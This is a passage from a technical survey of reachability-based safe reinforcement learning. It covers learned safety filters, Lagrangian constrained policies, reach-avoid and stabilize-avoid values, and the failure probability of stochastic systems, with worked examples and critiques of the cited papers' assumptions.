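A learned filter also inherits the errors of its value function. With exact values, the filter permits this acceleration at 10 m/s only if the wall is at least 11.62 m away. With values from the discounted safety Bellman equation at γ = 0.99, the minimum distance falls to 10.77 m, so the filter would let a car 11 m from the wall accelerate, and the car would then be unable to stop in time. A margin of 0.9 m corrects the error at this speed, but a faster car needs a larger one.

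### Racing from a camera image

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis et al., 2021) uses a filter to drive a simulated racing car. The system, SAGE, receives only the car's speed and a camera image, which an encoder network first compresses. The constraint function is minus the distance to the edge of the road, and the learner needs this distance during training.

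The safety value V_h* does not depend on the task policy, so Chen and colleagues could replace one constrained problem with two unconstrained ones, training one policy to drive fast and another to stay on the road. Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the algorithm cannot find the minimum in the Bellman equation by comparing every action. It uses the learned safe policy's action instead. That policy can at best match the safest one, so the substitution makes the estimate more cautious, whereas discounting makes it less cautious. To limit the discounting error, they raised γ from 0.85 to 1 during training.

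Chen and colleagues first compared learning rules on two small systems with known solutions, a double integrator and a Dubins car. They applied the safety Bellman equation and two methods that learn an expected sum of costs to the same randomly generated transitions, then scored each by the probability that it ranks a random safe state as safer than a random unsafe one. The safety Bellman equation scored close to 1 on both systems. The better of the other two methods did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on the Dubins car. However, those two methods learned from a binary failure signal, while the safety Bellman equation used distances. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage came from the maximum and how much from the richer signal, as Chen and colleagues partly concede.

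The main test was a 3.8 km lap of a simulated Thruxton Circuit, where an episode ends if the car leaves the road. The task policy used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues tested SAGE and a fixed filter, whose safety value they computed beforehand on a grid from a simplified car model with four state variables. Results for the drivers that learn are averages over five training runs.

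| Driver | Share of lap completed | Adjusted speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 62% ± 39 | 48.0 |
| Task policy, fixed filter, 3 m margin | 26% ± 11 | 49.7 |
| Task policy, fixed filter, 4.2 m margin | 49% ± 42 | 33.8 |
| SAGE (learned filter, 3 m margin) | 80% ± 23 | 53.3 |
| Controller that plans with a model | 100% | 45.1 |
| Human | 100% | 79.3 |

The fixed filter helped at first. With the larger margin, a driver taking random actions completed 64% of the lap, up from 0.5% without the filter. Early in training, the learning driver completed nearly 80% of a lap with the filter and about 5% without it, although the filtered driver went slower than 10 km/h. Results worsened as the task policy learned to drive faster, because the filter's emergency manoeuvre, braking fully and steering towards the middle of the road, made the car lose traction and spin. The manoeuvre was safe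 in the simplified model, which left out tyre grip, but not in the simulator. A filter protects the system only if its safe policy can recover from the states in which the filter intervenes.

SAGE learned its safe policy in the simulator itself and recovered more smoothly. It completed more of the lap than the unfiltered driver and drove faster, but the spreads of 23 and 39 points are large for five runs. The model-based controller completed every lap, so a designer with a usable model had a safer option than a learned filter.

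Chen and colleagues also tested SAGE in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. SAGE had far fewer violations than two methods with soft constraints, but earned less reward. They attribute the remaining violations to approximation error in the networks and acknowledge that SAGE loses the hard guarantee of the classical theory.

### One policy for reward and safety

A filter is separate from the task policy it corrects, and the combination can earn low reward, as it did in Rao and colleagues' hopper task. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) had already argued for a single policy. They point out that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the feasible set, and that the policy can pursue reward deeper inside.

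Let d₀ be the distribution of starting states and S_f the largest feasible set. Their problem is to choose π so as to maximise the average over d₀ of

V_r^π(s) if s is in S_f, and −V_h^π(s) if it is not,

subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in S_f

From a feasible state, the policy should earn as much reward as it can without ever entering the failure set. From a lost state, it should only minimize the worst violation, which alone does not return the system to safety. The car at 8 m and 10 m/s should therefore brake at once, no matter how much reward it would earn by keeping up its speed.

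If the starting states cover all of S_f, the constraint requires V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 at every state in S_f, so any policy that meets it has the largest feasible set as its own feasible set. Such a policy exists in principle, because with deterministic transitions, a policy that always picks an action with Q_h* ≤ 0 is safe from every feasible state. But if training starts only with slow cars far from the wall, the constraint does not restrict the policy at high speed and close range unless its own trajectories lead there.

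### A price on violation for each state

The problem refers to S_f, which nobody knows before training. Yu and colleagues get around this with Lagrange multipliers. A Lagrange multiplier is a price on violating a constraint, and an algorithm raises it while the violation lasts. A soft constraint limits a single average and needs one multiplier. Here there is a constraint for each state, so the multiplier becomes a function λ(s) ≥ 0. The policy minimises, and the multiplier maximises, the average over d₀ of

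−V_r^π(s) + λ(s) V_h^π(s)

This expression does not mention S_f. The behaviour of λ separates the two kinds of state. If a table held one multiplier per state, the update with step size β₃ would be

λ(s) ← max{ 0, λ(s) + β₃ V_h^π(s) }

At the feasible state of 12 m and 10 m/s, a policy that coasts for 0.3 s before braking has V_h^π = +1, so λ rises and late braking is penalized more heavily. Once the policy brakes in time, V_h^π is at most zero and λ stops rising. If the policy stops with distance to spare, λ falls back towards zero, and training can then optimize mainly for reward.

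At 8 m and 10 m/s, no policy gets V_h^π below +2. Every update therefore adds at least 2β₃ to λ, and because the step sizes β₃ sum to infinity, λ grows without bound. The V_h term then outweighs any bounded return, so the policy minimizes V_h, as the original problem requires outside the feasible set. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which introduced the multiplier network used here, contains the same argument for constraints on expected cost.

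Yu and colleagues cap λ at a large λ_max to keep it finite. They prove that the capped problem's solution approaches the original's as λ_max goes to infinity, provided both problems have a unique solution. With a finite cap, the two solutions differ slightly. At λ_max = 100, for example, a policy in a lost state would still make the violation 1 m deeper if that raised the return by more than 100 units.

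On the boundary, where V_h* = 0, whether λ stays finite depends on how sharply V_h changes with the action. At 10 m and 10 m/s, the car must brake fully. Braking 1 m/s² less hard for one step raises the value by 0.196. If this also raised the return by 1, a multiplier of 6 would outweigh the gain. But suppose an action x adds x to the return and has a safety value of x², so that only x = 0 is safe. The policy then chooses x = 1/(2λ), which is always slightly unsafe, and λ grows without bound even though the state is feasible. Textbook results on finite multipliers exclude such cases by requiring some slack in the constraint. The assumption that Yu and colleagues call strict feasibility doesn't exclude them, because it requires only V_h^π ≤ 0.

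### Three learning rates

The algorithm learns the reward value function, the safety value function, the policy and the multiplier function at the same time, and each depends on others that are still changing. It fits the two value functions to the current policy, updates the policy using both values and the multiplier, and updates the multiplier using the policy's safety value.

The convergence proof handles this with three step sizes that shrink over time. The value functions use β₁, the policy β₂ and the multiplier β₃. Each sequence must have an infinite sum, so that the updates can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that sampling noise dies out. The ratios β₂/β₁ and β₃/β₂ must both go to zero. For example, β₁ = k^(−0.6), β₂ = k^(−0.8) and β₃ = k^(−1) meet all these conditions, where k is the update number.

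The proof then goes from the fastest process to the slowest:

1. Compared with the value functions, the policy and the multiplier hardly move. The value updates are contractions for a fixed policy, so they converge to the current policy's values.
2. Compared with the policy, the multiplier hardly moves. The policy descends to a local minimum of the Lagrangian, the expression that it minimises, for the current λ.
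3. The multiplier climbs slowly while the policy keeps up with it, until the pair reaches a local saddle point, where neither can improve its side by a small change.

Under the stated assumptions, the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the constrained problem, which may have a much lower return than the best safe policy. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many updates, so it doesn't bound the violations during training or the number of steps needed to reach a safe policy. Ganai and colleagues add that neural networks can lose what they learned earlier, which makes safety after limited training hard to guarantee.

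The assumptions include finite sets of states and actions, episodes of bounded length, smooth function approximators and a policy class that can satisfy the constraint. The finite action set fits poorly with the proof, which differentiates the values with respect to the action. The constraint is on the undiscounted safety value, but the algorithm learns the discounted one, which can be negative even in lost states.

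Yu and colleagues discuss part of the gap between theory and practice. Their tasks have continuous states and actions, no general result guarantees the smoothness of their networks, and the learning rates of a finite run cannot sum to infinity. They write that they approximate the required separation by keeping β₁ > β₂ > β₃, but their settings do so only loosely. In the drone experiment, the policy's learning rate started at a fifth of the value functions' rate and ended equal to it, and the multiplier's rate rose from 3% to 10% of the policy's. Both ratios moved away from zero, although the policy and the multiplier also updated less often. In Safety Gym, the policy and the value functions had the same learning rate throughout. The experiments therefore test a useful procedure that resembles the one in the theorem but doesn't meet all of its conditions.

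### What the constrained policy learned

On a double integrator, Yu and colleagues compared the learned feasible set with a numerical solution, and the two nearly coincided. A controller with a control barrier function gave a smaller set. Their version of the function requires h to increase at a rate of at most −μh, for a chosen constant μ, so the permitted speed of approach falls as the system nears the boundary. Applied to the car with μ = 0.1 per second, the rule would allow at most 1.2 m/s at a distance of 12 m, although the car could still stop from almost 11 m/s.

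In the second test, reward conflicted with safety. A simulated drone moving in a vertical plane had to follow a circle of radius 1 m centred at a height of 1 m, but the constraint required it to stay between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, so the top and bottom of the circle were out of bounds. Training episodes started at heights from 0.25 m to 1.75 m with various speeds, so some began in the failure set.

The reachability-constrained policy ended with no violations and followed the circle closely wherever the constraint allowed. The policy with a control barrier function also had no violations, but it only moved horizontally. At vertical speeds of 1 m/s up or down, its constraint classified the whole permitted band as unsafe. The learned safety value produced a more sensible safe region, which shrank near an edge only if the drone was moving towards that edge. A third policy used a safety index, which,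 like the barrier function, is a hand-designed function of distance and approach speed. This policy flew above the upper limit. Two other methods, one with a limit on expected cost and one with a fixed penalty in the reward, earned higher returns by violating the constraint.

These results are averages over five training runs. Each evaluation used four fixed starting points from which the drone could stay safe by hovering, so the zero violation rate is weak evidence of safety from difficult starts. The learned feasible set covers many more states, but for the drone there was no exact solution to check it against.

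In Safety Gym, robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. Two tasks had 76 observation dimensions, and the third had 112 observation dimensions and 12 action dimensions. The reachability-constrained policy had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were comparable to or better than the other constrained methods'. The violation rates of policies with barrier functions and safety indices fluctuated near zero. Yu and colleagues report these results only as training curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. The barrier and index methods also depended on hand-set constants, and better constants might have narrowed the gap.

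The curves also show more violations early in training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because the algorithm explores the boundary of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a physical drone could crash many times before the policy converged.

### Why joint training can oscillate

Papers that predate this algorithm had already objected to training a policy and a multiplier together. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) described the three time scales as hard to optimise in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributed violations during training to oscillation and overshoot. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it is still low when a violation begins and still high after the policy has corrected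 it.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let x be the policy's distance from the optimum and y the multiplier's distance from its correct value. If the return and the safety value are both linear near the optimum, the Lagrangian is xy up to a constant. With step size β, the updates are

x ← x − βy,  y ← y + βx

Each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + β², so the pair (x, y) spirals away from the solution. With β = 0.1, its distance from the solution doubles about every 139 steps. A smaller step size for the multiplier slows the spiral but does not reverse it. Step sizes that shrink over time and a Lagrangian that curves upward in x can prevent the outward spiral, and the convergence proof relies on both.

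In *Feasible Actor-Critic* and the method of Yu and colleagues, a neural network represents the multiplier, which makes the problem worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2022 paper, describes two mechanisms. A weight change that raises λ at a dangerous state also raises it at safe states nearby, so the policy becomes too cautious there. Once the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network trains on other states and may lose the high λ it had learned for that one, which gives the policy a reason to go back. Zhang and colleagues report that the inventors of the multiplier network named oscillation as a main limitation.

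Their remedy adds a quadratic penalty on the violation, which acts immediately and does not wait for the multiplier to rise. In the small calculation, a penalty of x²/2 turns the outward spiral into an inward one that shrinks by about 4.6% per step. They also stop adjusting the network's weights by gradient ascent. Instead, they compute a target for each sampled state,

max{ λ(s) + ρ F^π(s), 0 }

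and fit the network to it by regression, where ρ is the weight of the penalty and F^π is a safety value or cost value function. They prove that the multiplier converges under standard assumptions, and they report better returns and safety than existing methods. But their problem requires safety from every starting state, so it has no solution if some starting states are lost. At such a state the target still grows at every update.

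Another way to avoid the oscillation is to drop the multiplier and estimate the largest feasible set before training any task policy. Zheng and colleagues do this in three consecutive loops, which learn the safety values, the reward values and then the policy. Policy updates therefore no longer change the safety values, although any errors in those values still affect the policy.

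## Returning to safety and reaching a goal

Learning the safety values before the policy still leaves open what the policy should do in states from which a violation is unavoidable. Yu and colleagues have it minimise V_h, the worst violation still to come, in those states. This limits the severity of the violation, but it can also keep the system in the failure set forever even when it could leave.

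Suppose a wheeled robot has driven into water that is too deep for it, and h is the depth beyond its limit in centimetres. It can cross a channel, where h is 3 for a single step, and then stay on dry ground, or it can remain in the shallows, where h is 2 at every step. Counting from the next step, V_h is 3 for crossing and 2 for remaining, so a policy that minimises V_h keeps the robot in the water. The discounted sum of costs is 3 for crossing and 2/(1 − γ) for remaining. At γ = 0.99 the sum for remaining is 200, so a policy that minimises the sum makes the robot cross. If γ is below 1/3, the sum for remaining is less than 3, and this policy also keeps the robot in the water.

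*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to the method of Yu and colleagues and adds another about training. V_h changes only if the worst violation changes. If the robot is already in the channel, stepping onto dry ground and returning to the shallows forever both have Q_h = 3, so the safety value gives the learner no reason to choose dry ground.

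### Minimising the total cost

For deterministic transitions, Ganai and colleagues replace V_h in Yu and colleagues' constrained problem with the cost value function V_c. The policy then minimises V_c^π(s) from a lost state, and the constraint for feasible starting states becomes V_c^π(s) = 0.

The optimal policy provably re-enters the feasible set whenever some policy can, provided γ is close enough to 1. The proof compares the cost of entering with the cost of never entering. Let H_max be the largest cost of any state and H_min the smallest cost above zero, and suppose some policy gets from s to its feasible set in m − 1 steps.

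1. That policy pays at most H_max at each of the m − 1 steps, so the cheapest way of entering costs at most H_max(1 − γ^(m−1))/(1 − γ).
2. A trajectory that never enters the feasible set must keep running into violations. If at most w steps separate one violation from the next, it costs at least H_min γ^w/(1 − γ^w).
3. Entering is therefore cheaper if the bound in step 1 is below the bound in step 2, that is, if

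H_max/H_min < (1 − γ)γ^w / [(1 − γ^(m−1))(1 − γ^w)]

As γ approaches 1, the bound on entering approaches (m − 1)H_max, while the bound on never entering grows without limit. So the inequality holds for every γ above some threshold.

For the robot, H_max = 3, H_min = 2, m − 1 = 1 and w = 1, so the condition is γ > 0.6. The true threshold is 1/3, which shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It can be very demanding. For γ near 1 it amounts to roughly

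1 − γ < H_min / (H_max (m − 1) w)

If the way out takes 20 steps, violations can be 50 steps apart, and costs range from 0.1 to 3, the proof requires γ above about 0.99997. A lower γ may work in a particular system, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also relies on two quantities that may not exist in a continuous system. With a graded constraint function such as distance, violations can be arbitrarily small, so there is no smallest positive cost. A trajectory with violations of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on never becomes safe, yet its total cost stays below 4 even without discounting. Minimizing cost would then never favor a path back to safety that costs 5. The proof also assumes that the longest gap w is finite because no gap can last forever, but violations at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on have finite gaps that grow without bound. In a system with finitely many states, neither problem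 arises for a fixed deterministic policy, because its trajectory must eventually repeat.

Even where the theorem applies, the designer may not want re-entry. At γ = 0.99, minimising the sum would send the robot through a channel with a violation of 150 to escape a permanent violation of 2. If 2 cm of excess water is a nuisance and 150 cm destroys the robot, minimising V_h is the better choice. Minimising the sum is appropriate only if the cost function reflects how much worse a deep violation is than a long one. The full algorithm, RESPO, extends the division between feasible and lost states to random transitions by weighting the two objectives with a probability of violation.

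### Putting a target into the value

Instead of changing how violations add up, one can give the policy somewhere to go. Let g be a target function, at most zero inside a target set and positive outside it, such as the distance to the target. The reach-avoid value is

V_RA(s) = min over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of max{ g(s_t), max over k ≤ t of h(s_k) }

The policy chooses a time t to count as its arrival at the target. Its score is the larger of its distance from the target at t and the highest value of h up to t. Some policy reaches the target from s without entering the failure set on the way if and only if V_RA(s) ≤ 0.

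For the robot, let dry ground be the target and g the distance to it in metres. Crossing the channel has a value of 3. Remaining in shallows 5 m from dry ground has a value of max{5, 2} = 5, so the policy now crosses. If the shallows are only 1 m from dry ground, remaining has a value of 2 and the policy stays. Multiplying g by ten would raise that value to 10 and make the policy cross, although the same states would still count as dry ground. A target can therefore bring the system back from a lost state only if missing it scores worse than the violation on the way.

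Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, made this value learnable from samples. Without discounting it satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V(s') } }

The inner minimum lets the system either count as arrived now or continue. The outer maximum keeps any present violation in the score. Like the undiscounted safety equation, this update is not a contraction, so they add a discount in the same way as Fisac and colleagues:

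V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ g(s), h(s) } + γ max{ h(s), min{ g(s), min over a of V(s') } }

If γ is again the probability that the episode continues, an episode that ends now counts as a success only if the system is already in the target and not in the failure set. (The Q-learning update printed in the paper has a maximum over the next action where this equation has a minimum, apparently a slip.)

The discounting error now has the opposite sign. In the safety equation, an episode that ends early escapes any later violation, so discounting makes states look safer than they are. In the reach-avoid equation, an episode that ends early never arrives, so discounting makes success look harder. Formally, max{g, h} is never smaller than the term it is averaged with, so the discounted value never lies below the true one. Suppose h = −1 throughout, g = 1 until the target and g = −1 inside it. With the target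 k steps away, the discounted value is

V = 1 − 2γ^k

At γ = 0.99, this is positive from k = 69 onward, so a goal that is certain to be reached in 69 steps appears unreachable. The same discount factor made a certain crash 69 steps ahead appear safe.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the states with a discounted value of at most zero always lie inside the true reach-avoid set, and that this smaller set grows as γ rises. It approaches the true set as γ goes to 1, provided the true set has an interior and the value is not flat along its boundary.

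A learned network can predict safe arrival from a state where its own policy then fails. Hsu and colleagues called this a false success and reported rates of 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a Dubins car, 20% for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables, and 23.3% for a game in which one car tries to reach a target before another catches it. Simulating the policy from a state before trusting the prediction removes these errors by construction, but requires an accurate simulator at run time.

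They also compared the reach-avoid value with an ordinary sum of costs, which gives a reward of 1 for entering the target and a penalty for entering the failure set. The test system was a point that drifts upward at constant speed and can steer only sideways. With a well-chosen penalty, training on the sum produced a decent policy, though its trajectories often passed close to the obstacles. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, policies trained on the sum failed to steer around them from the central region, even when training episodes ended at each collision. The reach-avoid policies were correct except near one edge of the reach-avoid set. The reach-avoid value needed no penalty weight but needed distance functions for both sets.

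### Staying at the goal

A reach-avoid policy has no reason to stop when it arrives. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a point mass whose target is the position 1 at any speed. The policy that arrives soonest passes through the target at speed, turns round and passes through it again, forever. They therefore pose a different problem. Let e(s) be zero in the goal set and positive outside it. The policy should minimise

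e(s₀) + e(s₁) + e(s₂) + …, subject to h(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

The total is finite only if e goes to zero, so a policy with a finite total must settle towards the goal. The constraint applies at all times, including after arrival.

To avoid a Lagrange multiplier, So and Fan use the epigraph form, a standard rewriting in optimisation. It adds a number z, which acts as a budget for the total, and defines

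W(s, z) = min over policies of max{ max over t of h(s_t), e(s₀) + e(s₁) + … − z }

If W(s, z) ≤ 0, some policy starting from s never enters the failure set and keeps its total within the budget z. The smallest such z is the lowest total that any safe policy can achieve from s. If W(s, z) > 0, no policy can both avoid the failure set and stay within the budget, but a safe policy may still exist with a larger budget.

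Suppose a system can take a short route with a total of 4 and a worst h of 0.5, or a detour with a total of 7 and a worst h of −1. With a budget of z = 3, the short route scores max{0.5, 1} = 1 and the detour scores max{−1, 4} = 4, so the policy takes the short route. With z = 7, the short route scores 0.5 and the detour scores 0, so the policy takes the detour. This is the smallest budget that brings W to zero.

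W also has a recursion, because each step simply spends part of the budget:

W(s, z) = max{ h(s), min over a of W(s', z − e(s)) }

The algorithm, EFPPO, is based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update moves the policy. It first trains a policy and W over many states and randomly chosen budgets. For each sampled state, a bisection search then finds the smallest budget with W ≤ 0, and a second network learns to predict that budget. At run time, this network supplies the budget and the policy supplies the action.

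The budget avoids a source of instability that comes with using a multiplier. In the Lagrangian methods that So and Fan compare with their own, the multiplier weights a sum of violations that is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise. As it rises, it scales up the gradients and destabilises training. The budget is subtracted inside the maximum, so it changes which term is larger without changing the size of either term's gradient.

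Their hardest test was a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables and four controls. The jet had to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet while staying inside a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high. The next table gives the share of trajectories that never violated the constraint and the share that reached the goal and stayed there for the last 50 steps.

| Method | Safe | Settled at the goal |
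|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.917 |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian method (CPPO) | 0.827 | 0.012 |
| EFPPO, fixed budget 0 | 0.792 | 0.837 |
| EFPPO, fixed budget 1.8 | 0.856 | 0.022 |
| EFPPO, learned budget | 0.823 | 0.843 |

EFPPO matched the Lagrangian method's safety and settled about 70 times as often. The two fixed budgets show the trade-off between safety and settling that the learned budget has to resolve for each state. The learned budget's safety rate is slightly below that of the larger fixed budget, which So and Fan attribute to errors in the network that predicts z. The two columns are separate counts, so they don't show how many trajectories both stayed safe and settled, but for EFPPO with the learned budget the share must be at least 0.666. Some random starting states may have been impossible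 to keep safe, so a safety rate of 0.823 doesn't mean that a better policy could have saved the rest.

The epigraph form does not solve the robot's problem in the water. From a lost state, the largest h is positive under every policy, so no budget brings W to zero. With a budget at least as large as any possible total, W equals the smallest achievable worst violation, V_h*. A policy that minimises this violation would again stay in the shallows.

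### Remaining safe after arrival

Some tasks require a system to visit a target once and stay safe afterwards, without staying at the target. The reach-avoid value is unsuitable for this because it ignores everything after arrival. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, define a reach-always-avoid value that counts violations at all times. With the signs converted, it is

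V_RAA(s) = min over policies of max{ min over t of g(s_t), max over t of h(s_t) }

To illustrate the difference with the car, suppose the target is any position within 5 m of the wall, so g = d − 5, and the car can only coast or brake.

| Value | What zero or less certifies | 12 m, 10 m/s | 8 m, 10 m/s | 12 m, at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_h* | safe forever | −2 | +2 | −12 |
| V_RA | reaches the target, safe until then | −2.5 | −2.5 | +7 |
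| V_RAA | reaches the target, safe forever | −2 | +2 | +7 |

At 8 m and 10 m/s the car is certain to crash, but it passes through the target first, so its reach-avoid value is negative. Hsu and colleagues consider such cases useful for some specifications, such as a rule that applies only until a vehicle reaches a certain position. A negative reach-avoid value is not enough for collision avoidance. A positive value also no longer means that the car is unsafe. The parked car is safe but can't reach the target, so both values that include the target are positive. A safety filter that treated them like V_h would intervene for no reason.

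Sharpless and colleagues prove that the new problem splits into two known ones. The learner first computes V_h*, then solves a reach-avoid problem with the modified target function

g̃(s) = max{ g(s), V_h*(s) }

Reaching the target now counts only at states from which the system can stay safe forever. From 8 m and 10 m/s, the car can reach only states where g̃ is at least 2, so the target no longer helps. Intersecting the set of states from which the system can reach the target with the set from which it can stay safe would not work, because the two may require incompatible actions.

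The same paper covers a task in which the system must visit two targets, in either order. The learner first solves a reach problem for each target. It then solves a third reach problem, in which visiting one target counts only to the extent that the system can still reach the other.

Both tasks can require memory. If a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with a target at each end, a policy that assigns one action to the middle position always sends it to the same end, even if it has just come from there. Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the best g and the worst h so far, and for two targets, they are the best value so far for each target. They prove that a policy using this larger state can do as well as the best possible sequence of actions, so more history would not help. The theorems assume deterministic transitions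 and finitely many states and actions.

The DOHJ-PPO algorithm learns the separate values and the combined policy at the same time. It starts the training runs for the separate problems from states that the combined policy has visited. Otherwise, a policy that only avoids hazards may settle in a region irrelevant to reaching the target. Without these starting states, the algorithm did no better than standard baselines.

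In the reach-always-avoid task, discounting can make the result too cautious or too optimistic. The algorithm learns the avoid part with the safety equation of Fisac and colleagues, which can give a negative value, meaning safe, to a state from which a crash is inevitable but distant. That value then enters g̃, so a target state of this kind can count as a valid arrival. Hsu and colleagues' proof that discounting errs on the cautious side does not cover this combination, because it assumes that the target function is correct.

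DOHJ-PPO ranked first or second among eleven methods in every task, measured by the share of 1,000 trajectories that met both objectives. The tests used a hopper, an F-16, Safety Gym and the HalfCheetah running robot. Most other methods often met one objective, but few met both as the systems became more complex. Baselines such as RESPO and the reach-avoid method of Hsu and colleagues were designed for different objectives, which explains part of the gap.

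Sharpless and colleagues also added random noise to HalfCheetah's velocities. Up to moderate noise, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate in the reach-always-avoid task exceeded the next best method's by 8 to 22%, but at the highest noise level all methods did equally badly. These comparisons use the best of three training runs for each method, so they don't show how well a single run is likely to do. The algorithm averages over random outcomes, whereas the exact theory averages maxima and minima taken along whole trajectories. These averages generally differ, and the paper leaves guarantees for random transitions to future work.

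## Random transitions and worst-case disturbances

Gusts of wind, sensor noise and policies that randomise their actions all make the next state uncertain. Most reachability methods for reinforcement learning do not account for this uncertainty. Five of the seven model-free methods in the comparison table of the survey by Ganai and colleagues assume deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, the worst future violation from a given state varies between runs. A designer can either estimate the probability of a violation or assume that every disturbance will be as harmful as possible.

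### How averaging hides a violation

Ordinary value functions handle chance by averaging over the possible next states. The obvious way to extend the safety value is to do the same:

V(s) = max{ h(s), E[V(s')] }  (averaged recursion)

Here E[…] is the average over next states. The following example has no discounting and no choice of actions. Suppose h is −1 now and −5 at the next step. The system then moves, with equal odds, to one of two states that it never leaves, where h is +2 or −6. Working backwards:

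1. The two final states have values of +2 and −6, which average to −2.
2. The state before them has a value of max{−5, −2} = −2.
3. The first state has a value of max{−1, −2} = −1.

Half the runs from the first state end in the failure set, even though the state looks feasible. The largest h is +2 in those runs and −1 in the others, so the expected maximum of h is 0.5.

The error occurs because the recursion averages +2 and −6 before comparing either with the earlier values of h. The large margin of the good outcome then cancels the violation in the bad one. In a good run, the −6 should not affect the result, since the largest h was the −1 at the start.

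This error always makes a state look safer than it is. For any number h and any random quantity X,

max{ h, E[X] } ≤ E[ max{h, X} ]

because max{h, X} is never below h and never below X, so its average is at least h and at least E[X]. In the example, the averaged recursion gives a positive value only if the chance of reaching +2 exceeds 75%. If the good outcome were −60 instead of −6, that threshold would rise to about 97%. A safer good outcome thus hides a larger risk of failure.

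When learning from samples, the algorithm computes max{h(s), V(s')} for each observed next state and then averages these targets. This moves the average outside the maximum but doesn't remove the problem. In the middle state the targets are +2 and −5, with an average of −1.5, so the first state again gets max{−1, −1.5} = −1. To get 0.5, the algorithm would have to keep the initial −1 until the random outcome is known, for instance by adding the worst h so far to the state, as Sharpless and colleagues do.

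Even the correct expected maximum doesn't show whether a state is safe. If the chance of +2 is only 1%, the expected maximum is −0.97, although one run in a hundred fails.

In current work, Rao and colleagues use a discounted version of the averaged recursion to define the safety value in JointSAC's theory. Averaging, like discounting, can violate their theorem's assumption about the sign of unsafe actions. Suppose the middle state in the example also offered an action that leads to −6 for certain. The state would then be feasible, but the unsafe gamble would have a value of −2, which indicates safety, so the theorem would not cover this system.

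### The probability of ever failing

The averaging error disappears if the signal records only whether a violation occurs. Let 1[h(s) > 0] be 1 if s is in the failure set and 0 otherwise. The reachability estimation function φ^π(s) is the probability that policy π, starting from s, ever enters the failure set. It satisfies

φ^π(s) = max{ 1[h(s) > 0], E[φ^π(s')] }

If s is in the failure set, both sides equal 1 whatever the next state is. Otherwise, the first term is 0, and the maximum equals the average because a probability is never negative. Taking the average inside the maximum therefore gives the same result as taking it outside. In the example, the final states have φ = 1 and φ = 0, and both earlier states have φ = 0.5.

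Ganai and colleagues introduced φ to safe reinforcement learning in the RESPO paper. They adapted it from the framework for random systems in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008). That framework uses dynamic programming and needs a known model, whereas Ganai and colleagues estimate φ from samples.

A policy's feasible set is now the set of states with φ^π(s) = 0. In a noisy system this set may be very small or empty, since even the best policy may have some chance of failing from almost every state. Ganai and colleagues therefore use the probability itself instead of requiring it to be zero.

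The binary signal discards the margins that made V_h useful, so a violation of 1 cm counts as much as one of 1 m. Replacing h with the cost max{h, 0} would keep the size of violations, and good outcomes still couldn't cancel bad ones because no value would be negative. But the averaged recursion would still underestimate the expected maximum. If the cost is 1 now and then 2 or 0 with equal probability, the recursion gives max{1, 1} = 1, while the expected maximum is 1.5.

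The quantity φ* is the probability of failure under the policy that minimises the expected total cost V_c. It need not be the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. Suppose one action always causes a violation of 0.1 and another has a 10% chance of causing a violation of 2. The expected costs are 0.1 and 0.2, so the cost-minimising policy takes the first action, and φ* = 1 although a policy with φ = 0.1 exists. The feasible states are the same whether they are defined by φ* or by the lowest achievable probability. If some policy has φ = 0, its expected cost is zero, so every cost-minimising policy must also have zero expected cost and never fail.

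### Weighting reward and cost by the risk

RESPO uses φ* to decide how much each state should count towards the task. Its policy maximises the average over starting states of

(1 − φ*(s)) V_r^π(s) − φ*(s) V_c^π(s)

With deterministic transitions, φ* is 0 or 1, so each state contributes either its reward value or its cost value. With random transitions, a state from which the safest policy fails 30% of the time contributes 70% of its reward value and 30% of its cost value.

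The problem also has a constraint, V_c^π(s) = 0 "with probability 1 − φ*(s)". This is hard to take literally, since V_c is already an average over all outcomes and is positive whenever there is any chance of a violation. The expression that the algorithm optimises is clearer. The policy minimises, and a multiplier λ maximises, the average of

(1 − p(s)) [ −V_r^π(s) + λ V_c^π(s) ] + p(s) V_c^π(s)

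where p is a learned estimate of φ*. Dividing the expression for a single state by 1 − p(s) gives

−V_r^π(s) + [ λ + p(s)/(1 − p(s)) ] V_c^π(s)

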